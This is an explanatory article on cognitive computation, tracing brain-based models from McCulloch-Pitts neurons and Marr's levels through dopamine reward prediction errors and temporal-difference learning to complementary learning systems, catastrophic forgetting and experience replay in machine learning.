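# Cognitive computation: what brain-based accounts of cognition claim and what they mean for machine intelligence

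## What cognitive computation is and what it sets out to explain

Cognitive computation is the study of perception, memory, decision, language and reasoning, together called cognition, as forms of computation. Researchers in the field assume that a brain carries these out by transforming information step by step, and that someone could in principle write down the steps and run them on a different device. They build their models from what neuroscientists know about brains, aiming both to explain how people and animals think and to design machines that work on the same principles.

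The name dates from the 1990s at the latest. In *Cognitive computation*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1995) described a discipline that links neurobiology, cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence (AI).

### From logical neurons to a journal

The idea of cognitive computation is about fifty years older than the name. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. A neuron either fires or does not, so they let its firing at a given moment stand for a statement being true. To simplify, they assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on the next) are active within a short window, and that a single active inhibitory synapse blocks it completely. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and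 that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, neurons behave as logic gates. A neuron that needs two active inputs computes "A and B", one that needs a single input computes "A or B", and inhibition supplies "not".

McCulloch and Pitts use an illusion as their worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels only cold. In their net, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and had stopped by the next step. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They also showed that a net of this kind, with a tape to read and write on, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the abstract computer that the mathematician Alan Turing had defined a few years earlier.

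They conceded that other nets, built on other assumptions, would produce the same illusion, so nobody can infer the wiring from the behaviour. Since their nets could not change, they handled learning by replacing a net that learns with a fixed one that behaves identically. They also conceded that this equivalence was not "a factual explanation" of learning.

Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, unlike the nets of McCulloch and Pitts, had connections whose strengths change with experience. According to *NeuroAI*, a 2024 historical essay in The Transmitter, this idea outlasted the perceptron and remains central to AI. McCulloch and Pitts also influenced ordinary computing. Theirs is the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on the EDVAC, the first outline of a modern computer's architecture.

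Valiant returned to the term in 1998, in *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*. He observed that intelligence, thinking and consciousness had proved hard to define, and he expected it to be easier to identify the basic functions that a nervous system must support. He used "cognitive computation" to name the area and style of computation that includes those functions. He had first studied how the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, could perform them within its biological limits, which include sparse wiring, components that an outside teacher cannot reach individually, and bounds on the strength of single synapses. When he turned to designing a machine, he dropped these limits because artificial systems need not obey them. He kept simple threshold units and made learning central. He thought the McCulloch-Pitts model may well be a valid architecture for intelligence,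 but that it gives engineers no useful guidance on how to build one.

Springer launched the journal *Cognitive Computation* in February 2009. In the opening editorial, Amir Hussain of the University of Stirling placed it where neuroscience, cognitive psychology and AI meet, nearly the same three fields that Valiant had named (Hussain, 2009). He asked for "biologically inspired" accounts of natural and artificial cognitive systems, on topics from perception and action through language and reasoning to consciousness. The ten invited papers in the first issue ranged about as widely. They included John Taylor's theory of the whole brain, Igor Aleksander's guide to work on conscious machines, and James McClelland's account of why computers were still far worse than people at recognising objects and understanding language. The journal's current *Aims and scope* page is broader, adding the social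 sciences, the humanities and practical applications, and still describes the discipline as "emerging".

Several other labels overlap with cognitive computation. Computational cognitive science usually means models of the mind as a reasoner that combines prior knowledge with new evidence by the rules of probability, often without any claim about neurons. A cognitive architecture is a program that specifies the permanent machinery of a mind, such as its memory systems and its way of choosing the next step, and uses that machinery for every task. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, count the symbolic architectures of the 1980s among cognitive science's important advances, though their builders tested them only against behaviour and did not use brain data. IBM used "cognitive computing" mainly as a commercial label for its question-answering system Watson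 and later products.

NeuroAI is the current name for research that uses artificial networks as models of the brain or looks to the brain for ways to improve AI. The Transmitter excludes the use of AI to sort neuroscience data, reasoning that this does not differ from using AI in any other science. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) called for investment in the field to speed up AI. A US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025 led to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026).

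### Artificial neural networks and training

Most models in this field are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Training on data sets the strengths of the connections. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2024) explanation of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, nodes with different values represent neurons, and connections that can grow stronger or weaker represent synapses.

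A unit receives some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The constant $b$, also adjustable, shifts the point at which the unit becomes active. A common choice of $f$ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a bend in $f$, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and $b$ is zero, the unit's output is 0.7.

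Suppose the right answer was 1, so the error is 0.3. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the size of the step depends on the input to that weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first and third weights each rise by 0.03, and the second doesn't change because its input was zero. The same inputs now give 0.76. (In practice $b$ changes too, but it stays at zero here to keep the arithmetic short.) Training repeats this over a very large number of examples. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then training changes all the weights together.

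Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the units in artificial neural networks use only a small part of what biological neurons can do and leave out even the action potential, the brief electrical spike by which neurons signal, though neurons could still implement the same functions. There is less reason to think that the learning procedure resembles the brain's. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, credits deep learning's success to features it shares with biological networks, such as neurons as the units that pass on information, but the precise rule by which synapses change in a brain remains unknown. A trained network might therefore resemble a brain in what it has learned but have learned it in a completely different way.

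### Marr's levels

The standard terms for this kind of partial resemblance come from the vision scientist David Marr. He argued that we have to understand a computing system at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

At the most abstract level, one asks what a cash register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these expectations define addition. The next level down describes how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. It might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying, or it might use binary. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil and a register full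 of transistors can follow the same procedure using different materials.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both addressed the same problem, but experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first. Algorithms that perform equally well under ordinary conditions often make different errors when pushed to their limits, so errors are especially good evidence about the middle level.

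Later writers have adjusted the scheme. In the first issue of *Cognitive Computation*, Kevin Gurney proposed four levels, treating mechanism and biological substrate as separate levels. However many levels are used, calling a machine "brain-like" means little without specifying the level at which it resembles the brain.

### Explaining, predicting and building

People in this field try to explain cognition, predict brain or behavioural data, and build better machines. These aims are easy to confuse, but success at one does not imply success at another.

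The gap between prediction and explanation has received the most attention. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) recall Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets accurately even though the theory behind them was false. A modern counterpart is a set of models trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics tasks, although the true law was simple and every training example obeyed it. Serre and Pavlick also discuss Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices across hundreds of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of participants it has not seen better than classical cognitive models do. But critics found that it can sometimes predict accurately without information about the task by using regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how the participants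 made their decisions.

Defenders of prediction reasonably reply that it is useful even when it doesn't explain. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), the paper for a contest in predicting brain responses to films, grants that for prediction and explanation "one does not imply the other", but lists three uses for prediction. An adequate explanation ought to predict, so prediction can rule out theories that predict poorly. Ranking models by accuracy can help show which of their properties matter. An accurate model can also simulate brain responses easily, so researchers can look for new effects in the simulation and then check them in living brains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) adds, against the other side, that models built around particular features that are easy to interpret mathematically have consistently fallen short at predicting large-scale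 neural activity.

Both sides can be right. Poor prediction counts heavily against a proposed explanation, but good prediction only leaves it as a candidate because, as McCulloch and Pitts pointed out in 1943, different nets can produce the same behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how far current methods overcome this problem. The programme for CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026), a set of debates at a cognitive computational neuroscience conference, included one in August on whether NeuroAI has the right methods at all.

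Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the strongest case for tying explanation to building a working model. Following Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, they argue that only a complete program that performs the task shows what the proposed parts do in combination. Newell complained in 1973 that psychologists were testing one yes-or-no hypothesis at a time and would never assemble a mind that way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also quote the line that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." If nobody can build a working model from a theory, the theory is probably missing something, but a machine may work for reasons that have nothing to do with brains. Valiant's discarded constraints also suggest that a correct account of the brain could make for a poor machine, if the mechanism is mostly a way of coping with slow cells and limited wiring.

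### Four questions, and ablation

Four questions help to keep these aims apart in any given case:

- What do the proponents claim about the brain, and at which of Marr's levels?
- What system embodies the claim? A running program usually contains a lot that the theory never mentioned.
- Did anyone test the part taken from the brain by itself?
- What follows for machines, if the claim is true and also if it is false?

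A program may combine one idea from neuroscience with a large training set and a great deal of ordinary engineering, so its score reflects the whole system. The usual way to measure what one part contributes is ablation, which means removing or replacing that part and measuring the change. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces this technical use of the word to Newell, who pointed out that even a system's designers often do not know what each part contributes. Replacement is generally more informative than removal, because removing a part may lower the score simply by making the system smaller. Substituting an ordinary component of the same size shows whether the brain-derived design itself made a difference.

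Ablations can mislead, as *ZenBrain* (2026) acknowledges. ZenBrain is a memory system for AI agents, with parts modelled on sleep, neuromodulators and other features of the brain. Its developers switched off fifteen components one at a time, at three levels of difficulty with ten random seeds each, in a simulation that used stand-ins for the real code. The sleep component was critical at every level. Six others were redundant at moderate difficulty but became critical as the test got harder, so testing only at moderate difficulty would have made them look unnecessary. Two more mattered only at the hardest level.

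Removing any of the remaining six caused no loss at any level. In the simulation, four of these multiply every similarity score by the same constant, so removing them could not have changed which memories ranked highest. A fifth acts only under a condition that the test never produced. The result therefore doesn't show whether the ideas behind these five are any good. Only the sixth, PriorityMap, looks like a part the system might be better off without, since removing it raised the score by 2.0% at the hardest setting.

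## Dopamine and learning from reward prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is using rewards to learn which actions to take. Psychologists first studied it in animals, computer scientists turned it into an algorithm in the 1980s, and in the 1990s neuroscientists recognised that the firing of certain cells in the monkey midbrain resembled that algorithm. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and how their synapses adapt. Neuroscientists claim that brief bursts and pauses in the cells' firing carry a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.

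### From conditioned animals to an algorithm

Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal starts to respond to a neutral cue once food has followed it often enough. Leon Kamin showed, with an effect called blocking, that animals do not simply link any events that occur close together in time. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) illustrate the effect with a rat that first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, again followed by food. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time, because the light already predicted the food.

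In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula. On each trial, the prediction attached to a cue changes by a fraction of the error, which is the actual reward minus the total reward predicted by all the cues present. If the light already predicts the full reward, the error is zero and the sound gains nothing. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that the formula does not represent time, so it applies only to experiments divided into separate trials.

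Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this restriction in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner estimates the value of each moment, meaning all the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Checking such an estimate directly would mean waiting for all the rewards to arrive. But if the estimates are right, the value now must equal the reward now plus the discounted value one step later, so any mismatch is an error that the learner can use immediately:

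$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is the TD error, $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, $V(t)$ is the current estimate of value and $V(t+1)$ is the estimate one step later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The learner then multiplies the error by the learning rate, a fraction, and adds the result to $V(t)$.

Suppose a cue appears without warning and a reward of 1 follows one step later. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and $\gamma$ be 1, so there is no discount. On the first trial the cue's value is 0, the reward produces an error of 1, and the value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. The table shows how this continues.

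| Trials completed | Value of the cue | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward arrives | Error if the reward is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

The error moves from the reward to the cue. Once the cue has a value, its appearance is better than expected, and the reward that follows produces almost no error. The example assumes that the wait before the cue has a value of zero, an assumption that mattered a great deal when researchers tested the theory on harder tasks.

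TD learning worked well in machines before anyone connected it with dopamine. Gerald Tesauro used it to train a backgammon program that played at master level.

### The recordings from monkeys

Wolfram Schultz had spent years recording single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the juice failed to arrive, firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The table shows this pattern. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded dopamine neurons responded this way. They responded alike to apple and juice, but a puff of air on the hand, which monkeys dislike, didn't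 set off the same bursts.

The claim that Schultz and colleagues drew from this covers two of Marr's levels, the algorithm (TD learning) and its implementation (the cells that broadcast the prediction error). They also showed how the error could guide behaviour. A rat in a maze may not discover a wrong turn until many steps later, so it needs a way to tell which step to blame. If dopamine rises whenever the situation becomes better than predicted, the brain can strengthen whatever the animal did just before.

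They acknowledged two weaknesses in their model. A single number can't represent what kind of reward arrived, so an animal that learned from it alone might walk towards food when it was thirsty. The model also needed an internal clock to predict when the juice was due. They assumed that the light sets off a chain of signals, one for each time step, each with its own adjustable weight, but they said that virtually nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over time. Modellers call such internal signals the model's states, and much of the later dispute is about which states to assume.

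Later recordings tested the TD part more strictly. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys worked through several steps towards a series of rewards. The dopamine neurons' responses closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and its prediction. The simpler Rescorla-Wagner formula does not include this sum.

### Causal tests

Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. The first step beyond them was to test the neurons with blocking, in which experimenters pair a new stimulus with a reward that another cue already fully predicts. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that leaving out the reward after the new stimulus later produces no dip in firing, because the stimulus never came to predict anything. An unexpected reward after it does produce a burst.

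Optogenetics lets researchers manipulate the dopamine signal directly. They insert a gene that makes dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then use a laser to switch the neurons on or off for a fraction of a second. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) applied this to blocking. Rats learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound and kept the sugar the same, which would normally have blocked learning about the new cue. In one group, they also activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, mimicking a positive error. When these rats later saw the visual cue alone, they looked for sugar more than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. Dudhabhate and Costa note that briefly inhibiting the neurons has the opposite effect and mimics a negative error.

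Similar experiments work in monkeys. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes one in which one picture came before juice and another came before the same juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. The neurons came to respond more strongly to the second picture, and the monkey preferred it within 20 to 25 repetitions.

These experiments show that a burst of dopamine can drive learning, but they leave open what is learned. In TD learning, a cue acquires value, a single number for how good things are. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three rat experiments that tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons while the animals learned about cues with and without reward. The cues did not acquire value, but the rats learned which event followed which cue, even when that event was worthless.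 Dudhabhate and Costa count results of this kind among the strongest challenges to the reward-only theory. One response is to broaden the prediction error, so that dopamine reflects errors about what will happen as well as how good it will be.

### Distributions and timescales

The classic algorithm also learns only an average. If a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and to nothing otherwise, its value settles at 5, the same as for a cue that always brings 5. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published a method, now called distributional reinforcement learning, that estimates the probabilities of the different possible rewards. They wanted to improve a program that plays Atari video games, and the method did so. Hessel and colleagues (2018) later tested its contribution by removing it from a larger game-playing agent called Rainbow. The reduced agent kept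 up with the full version for the first 40 million frames of play and then fell behind.

One way to learn a distribution is to use many units that react differently to good and bad surprises. Unit $j$ has one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones:

$$V_j \leftarrow V_j + a_j^{+}\,\delta_j \ \text{ if } \delta_j \ge 0, \qquad V_j \leftarrow V_j + a_j^{-}\,\delta_j \ \text{ if } \delta_j < 0$$

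In the example, a unit that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles at 7.5, where its upward and downward steps balance. A unit with the opposite ratio settles at 2.5. Both settle at 5 for the cue that always brings 5, so the spread among the units indicates how uncertain the reward is.

If brains do this, dopamine neurons should differ in how they respond to the same reward. A reward of 6 would be a negative error for the first unit and a positive one for the second. Dabney and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in mice that received water drops of seven different sizes. Some dopamine neurons switched from pausing to bursting at small drops, and others only at large ones. The neurons that switched at larger drops also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative errors, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in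 prefrontal cortex* extends the finding to single neurons in the primate frontal cortex, including the differences in how fast neurons learn from the two kinds of error. I think this is better evidence than the original match, because the engineers had no dopamine data in mind when they devised the method, and its prediction about individual cells could easily have failed.

Two *Nature* papers of 2025 extended this work. Lowet and colleagues recorded from the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, while mice learned about cues that differed in the average and the variability of their rewards. Striatal neurons encoded both. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the code for variability became disorganised but the code for the average survived. Masset and colleagues studied how dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards. A learner with a single discount factor of 0.9 assigns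 the same value, 0.729, to a reward of 1 three steps away and a reward of 0.81 one step away. A second learner with a factor of 0.5 assigns them 0.125 and 0.405, so the two learners together can tell a large late reward from a small early one. Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another.

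*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already built a model from many small learners, each with its own discount factor. In rats, discount rates also vary by region of the striatum. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals get faster from the lower striatum to its upper outer part, which may suit behaviour on timescales from seconds to hours.

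### The retrospective account

All of this extends TD learning. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed replacing it. In their account an animal doesn't learn by asking how often reward follows a cue. When a reward arrives, it looks back and learns how often that cue came before. It can then work out the forward prediction by Bayes' rule:

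$$p(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue}) = p(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

If a cue precedes 90 percent of rewards and occurs twice as often as rewards do, reward follows the cue 45 percent of the time. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), reproduces blocking and other classic results in simulation, so the older experiments cannot distinguish it from the reward prediction error theory.

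Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response should shrink as the mice gradually come to expect sugar in that setting, but it grew in every animal. In another test, two cues led up to a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Their TD simulation predicted that the mice would not learn, but all of them did. The results favoured ANCCR in all eleven tests. They concede, however, that they tested TD learning only with conventional states, and that someone could always propose different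 ones.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour led to water 75 percent of the time, then added extra water between these trials. The extra water came without warning for one group and after a different odour for another. Licking in response to the original odour fell only in the first group, and the dopamine response to it fell much more there than in the second. The ANCCR model predicts similar drops in both groups because the overall rate of reward is the same. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 settings of the model, and none reproduced the result.

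TD learning can explain it by including the value of the wait before the cue. Unannounced water makes the wait valuable, and the error at the cue is the cue's value minus the value of the wait. If the wait is worth 0.3 in the earlier example, the error at the cue falls from 0.96 to 0.66. But this prediction depends on which states the model uses. A version with no states for the wait predicted no drop, and one with a perfect clock predicted a drop in both groups. The best-fitting version assumes that, as the wait goes on, a mouse becomes steadily more confident that the next trial is near. Qian and colleagues had built those states by hand, so one could object that TD learning can fit anything. To answer this, they used the TD error to train small neural networks on only the sequence of odours and rewards. The networks developed similar states by themselves.

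*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that Qian and colleagues overlooked generalisation. When two odours lead to the same water, a mouse may treat them partly as one cue. Every drop of water would then still follow a cue, which would protect the original association without any prediction error.

The newest experiments come from the laboratory that proposed ANCCR. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave thirsty mice the same pairing of tone and sugar water at different intervals. With about a minute between trials, mice needed 94 trials to learn. With ten minutes, they needed about 9, so the total time was about the same. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after 3.6 trials instead of 36. The number of trials needed fell in proportion to the gap between them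 for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, but at an hour mice needed 3.6 trials, not the 1.3 that this proportion predicted. Having fewer trials a day didn't explain the effect, because mice given six trials a day, a minute apart, learned no faster. Rewarding only half of the tones, which doubles the time between rewards, halved the number of rewards that mice needed to learn.

Standard TD learning does not by itself predict this, because the modeller chooses its learning rate. In ANCCR the rule follows from updating only when a reward arrives. Burke and colleagues also tried a TD model with a learning rate scaled to the time between rewards. It matched the mice's behaviour fairly closely but not the final size of the dopamine response, and they regard the scaling as an arbitrary addition.

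New evidence also supports TD learning. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers stimulated striatal neurons that feed back to dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons responded with something close to $\gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$, suggesting that the wiring itself computes the TD difference. This is hard to dismiss, but a circuit that can compute the difference may not determine what an animal learns. The textbook version of the theory, with fixed states and a fixed learning rate, no longer fits the data. It is still unclear whether a better TD model or a retrospective one will replace it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the TD framework to be either heavily revised or abandoned.

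### What artificial systems share with dopamine

TD learning would still work however this dispute is resolved. It came from research on animal behaviour, and it worked in machines before the dopamine papers appeared.

Many current systems learn from the TD error or something close to it. In actor-critic methods, one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates value. The program strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected in that situation. Qian and colleagues show that the TD error approximates this quantity. Programs that play board and video games have also relied on learned values, often together with replay of stored experience.

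Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, often go through reinforcement learning afterwards, but the resemblance to dopamine learning is weaker here. In one widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. The average serves as the expected reward, but the method doesn't estimate value from one moment to the next, so in that respect it is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 formula than to TD learning.

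Backpropagation also computes a separate correction for every weight, whereas dopamine neurons broadcast a far coarser signal, even allowing for differences between cells. Engineers choose a network's reward and learning rate and usually stop changing its weights once training ends, whereas an animal's rewards depend on built-in drives such as hunger and thirst, and it keeps learning all its life. Animals can also learn from very few examples, and the mice with an hour between rewards needed fewer than four.

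## Two memory systems and the problem of forgetting

Animals can learn some things from a single experience, but an artificial neural network usually needs many small changes to its weights. Larger changes let a network learn something new quickly, but it then tends to lose what it learned before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that brains avoid this by having two learning systems. In their complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, works with the regions around it to store individual experiences quickly. The neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer sheet, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common.

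### Evidence from amnesia and sleep

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient who had had large parts of the hippocampal system surgically removed on both sides of the brain. HM could no longer form lasting memories of events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but had normal intelligence and seemed to remember more distant times. Patients with similar damage can still learn skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. In some severe cases the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

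Older memories might survive the loss of the hippocampus because they gradually become established in the neocortex. Alternatively, every experience might leave two traces from the start, a hippocampal one that fades quickly and a neocortical one that fades slowly. On the second account, nothing ever strengthens the neocortical trace, so an animal without a hippocampus should remember old events no better than recent ones. Three animal experiments found that older events were remembered better. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus before the hippocampus was lost.

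McClelland and colleagues proposed that replay, the reactivation of stored experiences, fills this role. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats and found that cells that fired together while a rat explored a place also tended to fire together when it later rested or slept somewhere else. This pattern was absent during sleep before the exploration.

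In 1995 there was little direct evidence that replay reached the neocortex or that memory depended on replay. By 2016, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland) could cite evidence that replay is coordinated between the hippocampus and the visual cortex, and that disrupting the bursts of activity that carry replay impairs rats' memory. Replay runs about twenty times faster than the original experience, so the brain can repeat an event many times in one sleep.

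### How the two systems divide the work

An experience activates cells across large areas of the neocortex, and the hippocampal system receives a compressed version of this activity. In one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, only about 0.5 to 1 percent of the cells are active at a time, and each responds only to a particular combination of inputs. Two similar events therefore activate mostly different cells, an effect called pattern separation, so storing one hardly disturbs the memory of the other.

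The connections among the active cells in the hippocampus strengthen quickly, so that part of the pattern can later bring back the rest. In an example from Kumaran and colleagues, someone who has met a lion at a watering hole just once should recall the lion on seeing the watering hole again. The recalled pattern travels back to the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there, which is why McClelland and colleagues call the hippocampus the teacher of the neocortex.

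Cells that keep similar events apart are bad at registering what the events share. The neocortex registers shared features better because it uses overlapping patterns, but it then has to learn slowly. Any single experience may be untypical, so the neocortex has to average over many by changing its connections in small steps. The best value for each connection also depends on all the others, so early in learning the signals that guide changes to it are weak and noisy.

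### Forgetting in a network with two weights

The problem appears even in a tiny network. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0.5. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, which the network already gets right. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0, but the network outputs 0.5.

Training on B alone changes only $w_1$, because the second input is zero. With a step size of 0.1, each training step on B shrinks $w_1$ by a tenth, and the weights end up at (0, 0.5). The network now solves B, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

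The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, and the network learns them if training interleaves the two. If each round presents B and then A, the first presentation of B lowers $w_1$ to 0.45. The output on A is then 0.95, so training on A raises both weights by 0.005. Over many rounds, training on B keeps lowering the first weight while training on A raises both, until the second weight alone produces the correct output for A.

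| Rounds | B alone: output on A (target 1) | B alone: output on B (target 0) | Interleaved: output on A | Interleaved: output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Interleaving is slower. Getting the output on B below 0.05 takes 22 rounds of training on B alone, but 50 rounds of two presentations each with interleaving. Interleaving also requires showing the network A again, although it had solved A from the start. In the theory, the hippocampus makes this possible by replaying experiences that are no longer occurring.

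Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with lists of word pairs. People learned a list of pairs such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" and "banana". Afterward, they could still recall more than half of the first list. A network trained in the same way forgot almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

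McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals until it represented robins much like canaries, and oaks much like pines. Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it began to give the same answers for other animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim and don't fly, while its answers about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but kept almost all of its earlier knowledge.

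Other researchers had already reduced forgetting by making a network's internal patterns overlap less. In the example above, A and B would no longer share a weight. But the overlap also allows a network to apply what it knows about robins to sparrows. Robert French pointed out in 1991 that removing it sacrifices much of this ability.

### Replay in machines

Reinforcement learning researchers used replay before the 1995 theory. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, introduced "experience replay" for a simulated agent that had to collect food and avoid four enemies on a 25-by-25 grid. Ordinary temporal-difference learning used each experience once and discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as getting caught, are harmful. The agent therefore stored the situation, the action,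 the next situation and the reward, and trained on them later. It replayed each game from the last step to the first, so credit for a reward reached the earlier steps sooner.

Lin argued for replay because it saved experience and time. The paper does discuss interference between memories, but as a danger of replay. Changing the weights for one situation also changes the outputs for others, so repeated training on bad old actions could distort the network's estimates. Lin's agents replayed only actions they were still reasonably likely to choose.

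*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. Successive moments in a game are very similar, so training on them in order makes a network's learning unstable. To avoid this, the DQN stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. This random sampling is closer to the interleaving of the 1995 theory than Lin's backward sequences were.

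Mnih and colleagues call replay "biologically inspired" and cite the 1995 theory, a review of replay in animals and Lin's work together. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also describes the method as inspired by neurobiology. Dharshan Kumaran, who co-wrote both the DQN paper and the 2016 update of the theory, told Research & Development World that the theory had inspired components of the network.

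Kumaran was in a position to know, and the theory may well have influenced the team's choices. But the algorithm already existed, and Lin had justified it on practical grounds. There was also a statistical reason to shuffle the experiences, since the usual training methods assume that examples are independent. Neuroscience was probably one of several sources for the method, and partly a justification for something engineers would have had good reason to use anyway. The idea of replay in the brain is older than Lin's paper, however, since Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus reinstates memories during sleep.

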